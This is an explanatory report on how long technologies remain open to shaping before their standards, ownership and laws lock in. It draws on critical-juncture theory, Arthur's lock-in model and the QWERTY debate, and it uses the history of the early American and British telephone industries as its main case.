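# How long new technologies stay open to shaping before standards lock in

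## What it means for a technology to be open or settled

A new technology usually goes through a period in which people can still choose its technical standards, its owners and the law around it, followed by a much longer period in which those choices are very hard to change. Britain got through the first period quickly with radio. Its first station to make regular, advertised broadcasts opened in February 1922 (Coase, *British Broadcasting*, 1950), and the public corporation that took over the service dates from 1 January 1927, less than five years later (Science Museum Group, *British Broadcasting Corporation*). The world has never adopted a common design for wall plugs, and more than a dozen types remain in use (EVS, the Estonian standards body, *How standards ensure safety of world's plugs and sockets*, 2025).

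This report uses a few terms with fixed meanings to describe how long people had to choose in each case. The first is "window", the period in which people acting deliberately can still change a particular choice with moderate effort and expense.

### Standards, markets and lock-in

A standard is a technical specification that lets products from different makers work together. The economists Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, give the thread sizes of nuts and bolts and the protocols of the internet as examples. They describe four ways to make products compatible. Rival designs can compete for buyers until one wins, firms can negotiate in a committee, or everyone can follow a dominant firm or a very large customer. If none of these works, makers can use gateways, which are devices or programs, such as travel adaptors, that let incompatible systems work together. Governments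 can also impose a standard by law, as they did in several of the historical cases.

Market structure is a separate matter. It covers how many firms supply a service, who owns them, and on what terms rivals can connect or enter. Two countries that use identical telephones can still differ in how many telephone companies they have and who owns them.

A network effect is the gain each user gets when more people use the same or a compatible product. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) distinguishes direct from indirect network effects. The effect is direct for a telephone, which becomes more useful to its owner as other people get telephones. It is indirect for a computer, whose owner gains because other people's purchases encourage firms to write more and better software for that machine.

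The installed base is the equipment, skills and contracts that people have already committed to one standard, and it can make that standard expensive to replace. In 2017 the REFIT Platform, an advisory panel to the European Commission, considered a citizen's request for a single plug across the EU. Its *Opinion on the submission by a citizen on Plugs and Sockets* (2017) estimated that the change would cost about €100 billion, create some 700,000 tons of electrical waste and leave old and new sockets side by side for more than 75 years, and the panel advised against it. The IEC (1986), the world body for electrical standards, had already published a common design for any country in need of a new system, but only a handful of countries have adopted it.

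Lock-in is a state that persists because no one gains by being the only one to leave, even if many would gain by leaving together. A household that installed the international socket on its own could not plug any of its appliances into it. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, attribute lock-in to network effects and to the cost of switching supplier, which can tie whole markets to early choices. The surviving design is not necessarily a bad one. Several designs can also be locked in at once, as with the different plugs used around the world.

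Here, an open choice is one that people can still change. Engineers use the word differently. To them, an "open standard" is, roughly, one that outsiders may build on, though Farrell and Simcoe remark that every side in a dispute tends to claim the word. The basic protocols of the internet are open in the engineers' sense but about as settled as anything in computing.

### Critical junctures

Political scientists have a related idea for constitutions, party systems and welfare states. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines critical junctures as relatively short periods with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period must be short compared with the process it sets off, and choices made during it must matter more than choices made before or after. That process is path-dependent, meaning its long-run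 outcome depends on the order of earlier events.

They attach several cautions, and three of them bear directly on technology.

The analyst has to specify exactly what was being decided, because a period that is critical for a country's party system may not change its type of government, and a quiet decade in national politics may be decisive for one institution. The claim that "the 1920s were a critical juncture for radio" is therefore too vague to test, but historical records can be used to check whether Britain chose who would own its broadcasting stations between 1922 and 1927.

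Capoccia and Kelemen judge the length of a critical juncture relative to the time until the outcome it explains. They would accept a decade for an outcome seen a century later, but not for one seen a year later. They add that a long juncture is less likely to stay open, because the ordinary constraints on action have time to return. They also distinguish junctures from tipping points. If a cause builds up steadily for thirty years and finally passes a threshold, the change may look sudden, but nobody had unusual freedom to act when it came.

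The third caution is to include near misses, cases where change was possible and people seriously considered it, but it did not happen. Capoccia's earlier work on European democracies between the wars covered both those that survived their crises and those that collapsed. Studying only the collapses could not have shown which decisions made the difference. Likewise, studying only the technologies whose standards or owners changed cannot show which decisions led to the change.

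Capoccia and Kelemen turn part of this into a formula, mainly as an aid to thinking:

criticalness = [(P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The first bracket is largest when the probability rises a lot and ends near certainty. A decision that lifts an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33 on that part, while one that lifts it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05, even if it came only hours before the event. The logarithm compares the length of the legacy with the length of the juncture. A ten-year juncture gets a factor of 2.3 if its legacy lasts a hundred years and minus 2.3 if it lasts one year. A negative score means that the period was not a critical juncture. Nobody can measure these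 probabilities for a historical case, and the two political scientists do not propose doing so.

Capoccia and Kelemen also fault their colleagues for borrowing too freely from economics. In a well-known illustration by the economist Brian Arthur, drivers on an island with no traffic rule end up on one side of the road through many small chance events. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in reality officials introduced a keep-right rule in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. Technologies have been settled in both ways, so it matters in each case whether thousands of buyers chose or a few ministers and company directors did.

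Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, a later handbook chapter, grants that a good deal of institutional change is gradual. Groups add new rules to old ones, or reinterpret the old ones, until the institution has become something else without any decisive moment. He also reports the view that where governments enforce rules weakly, a choice may not last long enough to leave a legacy. Both points limit any attempt to date when a technology became settled. A single date fits a standard that beat its rivals better than it fits a body of regulation that officials revised every few years.

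### One technology, several windows

A technology's technical standard, market structure and legal rules each have a separate period when they can be shaped, and there may be other such periods. These periods can end decades apart.

Who runs a technology can be settled years before other questions about it. The BBC became Britain's public broadcaster in the 1920s, before it had a television service, but it did not settle on a television system until 1937. In 1936 it alternated between John Logie Baird's mechanical system and an all-electronic one from Marconi-EMI, and early the next year it dropped Baird's. The lag was much longer in the American telephone network, whose ownership had been settled for decades before customers could freely attach other firms' equipment. A 1956 court ruling in the Hush-a-Phone case and a later decision by the Federal Communications Commission, the national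 regulator, opened the way for independently made answering machines, faxes and modems.

### Two clocks and a closing date

Two starting points are in common use, and they can be many years apart, so each case below is timed from both. The demonstration clock counts years from the technology's first working public demonstration, and the service clock counts from the first commercial service open to the public. The demonstration clock suits questions about how much warning inventors and governments had. The service clock is usually the fairer measure of how long a choice stayed open once customers had money at stake.

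Both clocks stop at the closing date, which is the year the last well-backed alternative was abandoned, absorbed or defeated in law, provided the result then stood for at least twenty years. An alternative is well-backed if a government, a large firm or a sizeable group of users was putting real resources behind it, so a lone enthusiast does not count. A reopening is a later period in which a settled choice can be changed again, usually after a new technology or a decision by a court or legislature.

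An invented case illustrates the rule. Suppose that in 1950 an engineer demonstrates a parcel tube, a pipe that blows small packages to houses. The first paying customers join in 1956. Makers offer a narrow pipe and a wide one, but the last maker of the wide pipe stops production in 1963, and narrow pipes have been universal ever since. Meanwhile, dozens of city firms run the tubes. In 1968 a bill to bring them into public ownership fails by four votes, and in 1971 the last independent firm sells out to a national company. In 1974 parliament rejects a proposal to let rival carriers send parcels through that company's pipes. In 1992 a court breaks up the company and orders the pipes open to all carriers, and both orders are still in force.

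| Choice | Last rival gives way | How long the result stood | Closing date | Demonstration clock | Service clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe width (standard) | 1963 | To the present | 1963 | 13 years | 7 years |
| Ownership (market structure) | 1971 | 21 years | 1971, reopened 1992 | 21 years | 15 years |
| Access for rival carriers (legal rules) | 1974 | 18 years | 1992 | 42 years | 36 years |

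The same court ruling affects the last two rows differently. The single company had lasted 21 years, so its window had closed and the court reopened it. The ban on rival carriers had lasted only 18 years, so 1974 does not count as the date its window closed, and that window stayed open until the ruling. The failed bill of 1968 changes none of the dates, but it belongs in the account as a near miss because leaving it out would suggest that the firms had settled the ownership question among themselves.

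The table also shows a weakness in the test. The twenty-year threshold is a convention, and a result can depend on it. If the court had ruled in 1995, the access question would have closed in 1974, and its service clock would be 18 years instead of 36. The test is also lenient for slow cases. On Capoccia and Kelemen's reasoning, a window that took thirty years to close should leave a result that lasts longer than thirty. Anything that seems to have settled after 2006 cannot have passed the test yet, so its date is provisional. Some choices never get a closing date because several rivals survive. The worldwide plug is one of these, although a government that wanted to unify plugs now would find the choice far from open. EVS places the loss of that chance before the 1950s, by which time most countries had built extensively around their own systems.

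Historians can agree on every fact and still date a window differently, as British radio shows. If the window is measured from first demonstration, a reasonable start is the daily test transmissions of speech and music that the Marconi Company sent from Chelmsford in February and March 1920. The station that opened at Writtle in February 1922 was regular and advertised, but Coase points out that its main purpose was to help amateurs with their experiments. A service for the general public began on 14 November 1922, when the BBC started daily transmissions from London (Kitcher, 2021, *This week in broadcasting history*). One historian may end the window in 1927, when the public corporation replaced the original company. Another may choose 1922, because Coase traces the origin of the monopoly to that year's negotiations, which would mean the window closed before most listeners owned a set.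 The monopoly was still in place when Coase finished his book in 1948, so either date passes the twenty-year test.

If the window closed in 1927, it lasted nearly seven years from Chelmsford, nearly five from Writtle and a little over four from the first BBC broadcast. With 1922 as the end date, it closed almost as soon as the service began. Where the sources for a case allow differences like these, this report gives a range of years and the reading that produces each end of it.

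## Why early choices become hard to reverse

Early choices about a technology become hard to reverse mainly because later users have reasons to copy earlier users. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated this with drivers on an island who settle by chance on one side of the road. His 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, models the process with two competing technologies, and the *Economic Journal* published the finished version in 1989. In the model, a market can settle on one technology without anyone deciding that it should.

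### Two technologies and two kinds of buyer

In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time to replace a worn-out machine, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half of them, the R-agents, would choose A if nobody else had bought anything, and the other half, the S-agents, would choose B. Each sale of a technology makes it worth a little more to the next buyer, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because more people use it.

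| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S-agent | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already bought each technology, and r and s are what one earlier sale adds for each type of buyer. The other terms are private preferences, so aR is larger than bR and bS is larger than aS. An S-agent gives up on B when A pays more:

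aS + s × nA > bS + s × nB, which rearranges to nA − nB > (bS − aS) ÷ s

So S-agents switch to A once its lead exceeds the strength of their preference for B divided by the gain from each sale. Likewise, R-agents switch to B once it leads by more than (aR − bR) ÷ r.

Suppose an S-agent thinks B is worth £99 more than A before counting earlier sales, and each earlier sale of a technology adds £2 to its value. When A leads by 49 sales, the lead is worth £98 and the S-agent still buys B. When A leads by 50, the lead is worth £100 and the S-agent buys A. R-agents already buy A, so every later sale goes to A and its lead keeps growing.

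Arthur imagines an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which buyers will arrive. To that observer, the lead follows a random walk, rising by one when an R-agent arrives and falling by one when an S-agent does, with each equally likely. The two switching points are absorbing barriers, meaning that the walk stops when it reaches either of them, and it is certain to reach one eventually.

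If a market locks in when either technology leads by 50 sales, lock-in takes 2,500 sales on average. When the lead is d, the next sale is equally likely to change its square to (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², and the average of those is d² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by one per sale on average, and it is 50², or 2,500, at lock-in. The wait varies widely, though, and about one such market in ten would lock in within 650 sales, while another one in ten would still be open after 5,100.

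It takes ten years to reach 2,500 sales at 250 a year, but only one year at 2,500 a year. The model measures time in adoptions, so the number of years earlier technologies stayed open is a poor guide to how long a technology will stay open if people adopt it ten times as fast. The distance to the barriers matters even more than the speed of sales, because the average wait grows with the square of that distance. If each sale added £4 instead of £2, the barriers would be 25 sales away and the average wait would drop to 625 sales.

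The long wait also depends on an even split between the two kinds of buyer. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, gives the general formula for each technology's chance of winning, and standard results on random walks give the average wait. With the barriers still at 50, the chances and average waits are as follows.

| Share of buyers who lean towards A | Chance that A wins | Average sales before lock-in | Years at 250 sales a year | Years at 2,500 sales a year |
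|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2,500 | 10 | 1 |
| 51% | 88% | about 1,900 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| 55% | over 99.99% | 500 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 60% | over 99.99% | 250 | 1 | 0.1 |

A contest lasts only if buyers are almost evenly divided. Even a one-point tilt makes A a strong favourite.

Lock-in is weak at first and strengthens as the lead grows. When A leads by 50, a discount of just over £1 on B would win over the next S-agent. After 450 more sales, all to A, the discount would have to exceed £901. Those sales take nearly two years in the slow market and about two months in the fast one. Subsidies and discounts are far more effective early. A £20 subsidy for A from the first buyer onward would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, whereas £20 off the price of B once A leads by 500 would not change any buyer's choice.

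The winning technology may not be the better one. Suppose all buyers are alike, and technology A gives each buyer £10 plus £1 for every earlier sale of A, while B gives £5 plus £3 for every earlier sale of B. The first buyer chooses A and so does everyone else, but from the fourth buyer onwards, each would have done better if everyone had chosen B from the start. Arthur thought something like this might have happened to the steam car. Petrol engines seem to have gained a decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than their steam rivals. He admitted that engineering claims about steam's potential need caution.

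### What the model leaves out

This lock-in does not happen when a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so buyers turn to less widely used alternatives and the market stays shared. Competing technologies can also coexist if the gains from extra users eventually level off.

Arthur deliberately kept the rest of his model simple. Buyers cannot delay their purchase, and they look only at past sales. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut prices to get ahead. Returns do not change with time alone.

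Relaxing these assumptions can make lock-in come sooner or later. People choosing between standards care which one will win, and Arthur expected their guesses about the winner to be self-fulfilling, which would tend to speed up lock-in. *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors* (Greenstein, 1994), a review of research on networks, describes buyers who can wait until a standard looks safe and then rush to adopt it. In such a market, sales may be slow for years and then rise in a short burst that settles the standard, so that the few early buyers largely decide which one wins. Firms that own rival standards may also offer new customers low introductory prices, which can prolong the competition. Greenstein's main criticism is that economists treat lock-in as stricter than it is. Makers regularly revise parts of a standard, and some features are easier to change than others.

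### Laws and political institutions

Ownership and law can also become entrenched, though they don't depend on sales in the same way. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that political arrangements are at least as prone to reinforce themselves as technologies are. He starts from Arthur's list of reasons a technology becomes more attractive with use: high set-up costs, learning, the benefits of fitting in with others, and the wish to back the likely winner. The economic historian Douglass North had already applied the list to institutions. A new telephone regulator, for example, is expensive to set up. Its staff and the companies learn its procedures, other agencies write rules that fit with it, and everyone plans on it still being there. North gives the example of a society whose institutions reward piracy, where people will invest in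 becoming good pirates.

Pierson then adds features specific to politics. Most political goals need many people to act together, so a supporter has little reason to back a cause that looks lost. Rules are numerous and legally binding, and people cannot simply switch to an alternative as they might in a market. Whoever holds authority can use it to gain more, as when a company with a legal monopoly spends part of its profits on lobbying to keep that monopoly. Politics is also hard to interpret. People may go years without blaming a bad law for its effects because so many other things happened at the same time.

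Early choices are also harder to reverse in politics than in markets. Competition weeds out poor arrangements less reliably, politicians often think no further than the next election, and constitutions and legislatures usually make it harder to change a rule than to keep it. A government that grants an exclusive licence for a new service may therefore settle who will own the service before it has many customers.

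Pierson also gives an example with a less stark result than Arthur's market. An urn holds one red ball and one black one. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The first draw raises the chance of drawing that colour again from one in two to two in three, but once the urn holds 100 balls, each draw changes the chance by less than one percentage point. The mixture settles, but at almost any proportion, so a hundred trials would probably end in a hundred different mixtures. Pierson suspects that many real cases are closer to a choice between two end states. Still, the urn illustrates how a mixed system, with some public and some private owners, can be as hard to change as a monopoly.

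### Why acting early is difficult

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British writer David Collingridge, explains why governments may not act early even though doing so is much cheaper. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so much of life depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

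The economic historian Paul David made a similar argument about technical standards in *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987). He argued that governments can steer a network technology at moderate cost only during a brief and uncertain window. He called public agencies "blind giants" because they have the most power over a technology's future when they know least about what to do. Any choice they make may also create "angry orphans", people who have invested in a system that then loses its support.

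Inventors and companies are not much better at seeing ahead. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) recalls that the Remington engineers who finished the first commercially successful typewriter with a QWERTY keyboard did not foresee touch-typing manuals. The firms behind the rival Betamax and VHS video cassettes did not anticipate how much films on tape and rental shops would matter. All of them had sensible commercial reasons for what they did, but they were not thinking about the larger system that other people would build around their products.

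### Is bad lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history can affect which technology wins, but they doubt that markets stay stuck with costly mistakes. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, the outcome depends on history but is no worse than the alternatives. Driving on the left or on the right is an example.
- In the second degree, people regret the outcome with hindsight, but they made the best choice they could with what they knew.
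- In the third degree, the outcome is worse than a known alternative, and people could have avoided it or could still leave it for less than they would gain.

They regard only third-degree cases as real market failures, and they expect few of them. If moving everyone to a better standard would cost £10 million and be worth £15 million, somebody could make money by arranging it. Patents and capital markets let the owner of a better technology accept early losses and recover them later. An entry on the legal site FindLaw limits the term in a similar way, using "lock-in" only for bad outcomes where better options are known and the costs of switching are not high.

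The best-known test case is the ordinary typewriter keyboard, called QWERTY after its first six letters. According to Arthur, the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Typists then learned the layout, employers bought machines to suit them, and the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. In 1985 David argued that the world had passed up a better design, the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932. His evidence included US Navy experiments suggesting that typists retrained on Dvorak would produce enough extra output to repay the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work.

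Liebowitz and Margolis rechecked the sources and published a rebuttal in 1990. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a largely appreciative review of their work, summarizes their findings. The 1944 Navy study had serious faults, including the way it cut off part of the QWERTY sample. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was serving in the Navy as its leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and Liebowitz and Margolis strongly suspect that he had a hand in the tests. An earlier book by Dvorak and his colleagues compared students of different ages and abilities with no control group. In 1956 Earle Strong ran a better-controlled experiment for the US government's General Services Administration and found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak over giving them more training on QWERTY, though Liebowitz and Margolis concede that his study also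 has faults. Later ergonomic research found no clear advantage for Dvorak either.

The sceptics have the stronger argument on the narrow question of which keyboard is faster. The evidence that Dvorak would have repaid the cost of switching is weak, and economists can no longer use QWERTY as proof that markets lock in bad technology.

David's reply was mostly about what would count as proof. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why, if a better keyboard existed, an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not adopted it. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls this argument circular because it assumes that markets would correct any failure. He also asks why only those who think the losses are large should have to prove it, when the sceptics have not shown that the losses are small.

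In the 2000 essay, David objects to the third degree itself. If everyone could gain by moving, even after paying for the move, rational people would have moved already, so the category is almost empty by definition. An earlier choice may itself have made escape too expensive to be worthwhile. He had pointed to the $300 billion he expected the world to spend on the millennium bug, which arose because old programs stored years as two digits. McCloskey thought this small beside the world economy. David answered that it was about as much as all foreign direct investment in emerging markets over the previous decade.

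Pierson argues that the prospect of profit is much less likely to correct a poor early choice in law than in a product such as the keyboard. Even if farsighted investors can rescue a better product, no one can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for a fairer regulator.

The dispute over whether locked-in standards are inefficient matters less than it might seem for estimating how long a technology stays open to shaping. David uses "lock-in" much as this report does, for any settled state that a market cannot leave without an outside shock, whether that state is good, bad or no different from the alternatives. The keyboard is therefore locked in even if QWERTY is as good as any other layout. He also warns that keyboards are unusual because their layout settled long ago and the machines are still in use. Most settled arrangements are disturbed more often.

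### Keeping options open

Where early adoption encourages further adoption, David recommends that governments try to keep the market from settling on one technology too soon and use the time to learn more about the choices. This is nearly the opposite of picking winners, which critics have assumed anyone who believes in path dependence must want governments to do.

Arthur pointed out that a government would struggle to keep road and rail in balance by subsidizing whichever has fallen behind, because small subsidies achieve nothing and large ones may drive out the leader instead.

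A gateway is a gentler method. In the £99 example, suppose a converter gives users of B half the benefit of every sale of A, and vice versa. Each sale then adds £2 to one technology and £1 to the other, so a lead of one sale is worth only £1. The barriers move out from 50 sales to 100. The average wait rises from 2,500 sales to 10,000, or from ten years to forty in the slow market and from one year to four in the fast market.

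Delaying a standard means that people go without its benefits for longer. David would weigh that loss against the value of what they are likely to learn in the meantime, so the right time to commit depends on how fast useful information is arriving.

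## The telephone: from patent monopoly to regulated monopoly

The American telephone business was a monopoly twice, with about thirty years of competition in between. Alexander Graham Bell's patents protected the first monopoly until 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered, and by the end of 1907 they ran about half the country's telephones. By the mid-1920s rival exchanges had disappeared, and towns had a single telephone company under a public regulator. That arrangement lasted until the government broke up AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, in 1984.

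### The patent monopoly, 1876 to 1894

Bell received his two main patents in March 1876 and January 1877. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) dates his first call, a private test with his assistant, to 10 March 1876. He showed the telephone to the public that June, at the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia. The demonstration clock therefore starts in 1876, and the service clock in 1877, when commercial development began.

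Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, entered the telephone business in 1878 with instruments by Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray. Bell's company sued, and the two sides settled in November 1879. Under the terms described in Milton Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997), a history of early American telephone competition, Western Union would leave the telephone business for seventeen years and sell Bell its exchanges and telephone patents. In return, Bell would stay out of telegraphy and pay Western Union 20% of its income from renting telephones.

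Smaller firms kept trying to compete with Bell. In 1884 the Baxter company opened an exchange in Utica, New York, and signed up 300 subscribers, but had to close when Bell sued. An Indiana farmer, John Crump, bought telephones from Canada to link his house with a tenant's, but Bell's agents confiscated them. Meanwhile, Bell charged its local companies $14 a year for each telephone, which cost about $4 to make.

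Theodore Vail, Bell's general manager, wanted to keep control after the patents ran out. His contracts with the local companies reserved the connections between their exchanges for the parent company, so a local company that broke away could lose its link to other towns.

The American telephone monopoly lasted only fourteen years after the 1879 settlement. The closing rule requires twenty, so 1879 does not count as a closing date. Ownership must have looked settled in 1880, with Western Union out of the business, but anyone could have worked out from the patents when the market would open again.

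### Competition, 1894 to 1913

More than a thousand commercial independents began operating between 1894 and 1898. Most of those that survived were in the Midwest, in places Bell had neglected. Bell had concentrated on big cities and the long lines between them, while merchants in a market town mainly wanted to call the surrounding villages. Farmers also strung their own wires from house to house, then bargained with both Bell and the independents for a connection to town.

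Mueller reproduces AT&T's yearly counts of independent telephones, which are in thousands here.

| End of year | Connected to Bell | Outside Bell's network | All independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 10 | 328 | 338 |
| 1900 | 20 | 500 | 520 |
| 1901 | 48 | 692 | 740 |
| 1902 | 84 | 970 | 1,054 |
| 1903 | 121 | 1,124 | 1,245 |
| 1904 | 167 | 1,348 | 1,515 |
| 1905 | 246 | 1,596 | 1,842 |
| 1906 | 297 | 1,862 | 2,159 |

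According to the Purple Motes blog post *early U.S. telephone competition*, Bell's share of American telephones fell from 89% at the start of 1894 to 50% at the start of 1908, when the country had 6.1 million telephones. Some independent companies had agreed to connect with Bell. The rest formed a rival network with about 2.3 million telephones in 1907, a little over a third of the total.

Until 1901 Bell refused to connect with any independent telephone company. That hurt Bell more than its rivals, since thousands of small towns had no Bell exchange and could be reached only through an independent. In late 1901 Bell began offering connections to companies that did not compete with it, provided they used Bell's telephones and no rival's long-distance lines. In Emporia, Kansas, where the independent had 1,200 subscribers and Bell had 131, Bell closed its exchange in 1905 and connected the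 independent to its own network. The company continued to serve the town, but other independents lost their connection to it.

### How two exchanges worked in one town

Competing exchanges in the same town did not connect, so a Bell subscriber could not call an independent subscriber across the street. In 1904 rival exchanges operated in 483 American towns and cities, 60% of those with more than 5,000 people.

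Louisville, Kentucky, had 16,263 telephone subscribers in 1910, and the independent company had about a thousand more than Bell. Anyone who wanted to reach all of them had to rent a telephone from each company, and 2,923 subscribers did. They were mostly businesses with customers all over the city. Among banks and trust companies, 86% had both telephones, compared with 30% of lawyers, 11% of saloons and 9% of households.

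Large businesses printed both numbers in their advertisements, and many arranged to have the same number on each exchange. A household with one telephone could therefore reach most large firms, whichever company it used. People could go to a drugstore to call a friend on the other system. Every druggist in Louisville had a telephone, which customers could usually use free, and about half had telephones on both systems.

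The independents argued that a second telephone was a small price for a much larger network. In Indianapolis in 1898, a business paid Bell $72 a year to reach 2,286 subscribers. After a competitor arrived, the business could rent both telephones for $94 and reach about 21,000.

Customers could also leave a company together, which people in a locked-in market find hard to do. After Bell raised its rates in Paducah, Kentucky, nearly all the city's retail merchants ordered their Bell telephones removed on 1 June 1911 and switched to the independent company. Bell lost 700 subscribers in two months.

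The balance between exchanges did not always last. In Buffalo, New York, Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers as the independent by 1916, and the independent kept shrinking after it installed automatic switching. In nearby Jamestown, the same independent had the larger exchange and its lead over Bell was growing. This resembles Arthur's model, with a separate contest in each town. While the number of subscribers in a town was growing quickly, a smaller exchange could survive by recruiting newcomers. Once growth slowed, more and more people chose the larger exchange.

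### Universal service

Vail, who had left the company in 1887, returned as president of AT&T in 1907 and introduced the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service" in that year's annual report. "Universal service" now means affordable telephones for everyone, but Mueller shows that Vail meant a single, centrally managed network through which every subscriber could call every other. In return for a monopoly, he would let public commissions regulate rates and service.

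AT&T was also buying its rivals, and by 1913 it faced antitrust suits and a plan in Congress to nationalize long-distance lines. On 19 December 1913 its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the Justice Department a set of promises now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell the controlling stake in Western Union it had acquired in 1909, stop buying competing independents, and open its long-distance lines to independent exchanges on certain conditions.

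Mueller argues that the purpose of this letter was to preserve competition within towns, though historians often treat it as the end of telephone competition. Its terms support him. It offered connections only between exchanges more than fifty miles apart, while about 95% of calls were over shorter distances. Independents had to pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge, and Bell's subscribers could not call the independents' subscribers.

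The ban on purchases had more effect, but the Justice Department let companies get around it by exchanging territory. In western New York, Bell took the Buffalo area while the independents took Rochester and Jamestown. Each side kept roughly as many telephones as before, and competition ended in all three cities. Nationwide, the number of places with rival exchanges fell from 2,290 in 1911 to 1,864 at the end of 1913, about 1,450 in early 1918 and about 1,000 after the war.

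Los Angeles came close to two other outcomes, compulsory connection between the rival companies and city ownership. In June 1915 its voters backed compulsory connection by 63,194 to 14,921, but that year they rejected city ownership by about 30,000 votes to 20,000. The city's utility engineer, James Barker, had already estimated that a joint switching centre would cost about $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, nearly a third of the two companies' combined revenue. The city then used the expiry of Bell's franchise to require a merger, and a single Bell-owned company began operating in May 1917.

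The federal government took over the telephones in 1918 as a wartime measure, ran them through the Post Office, and returned them to their owners in 1919. Public ownership never had such strong backing again. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 then allowed competing telephone companies to merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator. Bell bought its main Kentucky rival, including the Louisville exchange, in 1924, the year Mueller gives as the end of the period of rival exchanges.

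The window for competition between telephone companies therefore closed between 1921, when Congress accepted local monopoly, and 1924. By 1922, AT&T already controlled about four-fifths of the American telephone business (King 1922, *Telephones*). The Communications Act of 1934 came after the window had closed. It moved existing federal powers over radio and telephones into a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the Act's House sponsor, Sam Rayburn, said that it did not change existing law.

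### Was the monopoly natural?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market at a lower cost than two or more could. Brookings gives the usual account of the telephone, in which duplicating wires and switches made little sense and each area moved towards a single network.

Competition duplicated telephone service. *The Expansion of the Business*, a chapter of Herbert Casson's 1910 history of the telephone, estimates that 250,000 Americans were paying for two telephones, at a waste of at least $10 million a year. Competition also ruined many companies. Independents often promised low rates, forgot to allow for replacing worn-out equipment, and then had to ask for increases of 20 to 50%.

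Mueller replies that the main benefit of having one company went to customers, who could reach everyone with one telephone, and that a larger exchange was not cheaper to run. Each new subscriber had to be able to reach all the others, so the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of subscribers. 100 subscribers can form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500. In the early 1880s one Bell manager thought rates would probably have to rise by $5 for every 100 new subscribers. Economists who studied Bell's costs decades later disagreed about whether its size saved money.

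The two sides also drew different conclusions from what seems to be the same study, which compared twelve cities with one telephone company and twenty-seven with two. AT&T's internal figures, which Mueller found in its archives, were 8.2 telephones per 100 people in the cities with one company and 11.2 in those with two, a difference of 37%. Casson reported a difference of only about 11% and wrote that one user in five in the competitive cities had two telephones. Counting each of those users once cuts the 37% to about 14%, close to Casson's figure. Competition probably brought in more users, but many of the extra telephones were second ones.

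The strongest evidence for Mueller's view comes from small towns and rural areas, where new companies were still trying to enter the market. In Ohio, small companies kept applying to compete with existing ones, and the state commission refused them whenever it had the power. In 1912, in the village of New Washington, it turned down a company that offered lower rates and had the village government's support. Regulators would have had little need to forbid competition if a single company were always the cheaper supplier.

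Still, Buffalo suggests that many towns would have ended up with one exchange even without regulators, as long as the rival networks stayed separate. Governments could decide whether to make rivals connect, and Barker's figures show why that looked expensive in a large city with manual switchboards. Connecting the networks would have kept more than one company in business, at least for a while, but most cities chose to merge them.

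### Britain

British courts settled who controlled the telephone in December 1880, the year after London's first exchange opened. In a case against the Edison Telephone Company of London, judges ruled that a telephone was a telegraph under Acts that Parliament had passed before Bell's invention. The Post Office had a monopoly on telegraphs, so private telephone companies now needed its licence.

Ownership remained unsettled for much longer. The Post Office licensed private companies and some town councils, took over the trunk lines between towns in the 1890s, and bought out the dominant National Telephone Company when its licence expired at the end of 1911. The Post Office then ran the whole system except for a few local services, such as the one run by Hull's city council.

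| Choice | Closing date | Demonstration clock | Service clock | When it reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: public or private ownership | 1919 | 43 years | 42 years | Still settled |
| United States: one company or several | 1921–1924 | 45–48 years | 44–47 years | From 1969 |
| Britain: Post Office control in law | 1880 | 4 years | 1 year | 1981 |
| Britain: public or private ownership | 1912 | 36 years | 33 years | 1984 |

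The American window for competition looks shorter, at 27 to 30 years, if counted from 1894, when rivals could first enter legally.

### What reopened the American market

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, its manufacturing company. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree (a court-enforced settlement) that left AT&T intact but made it license its patents to other firms and stay out of most unregulated businesses.

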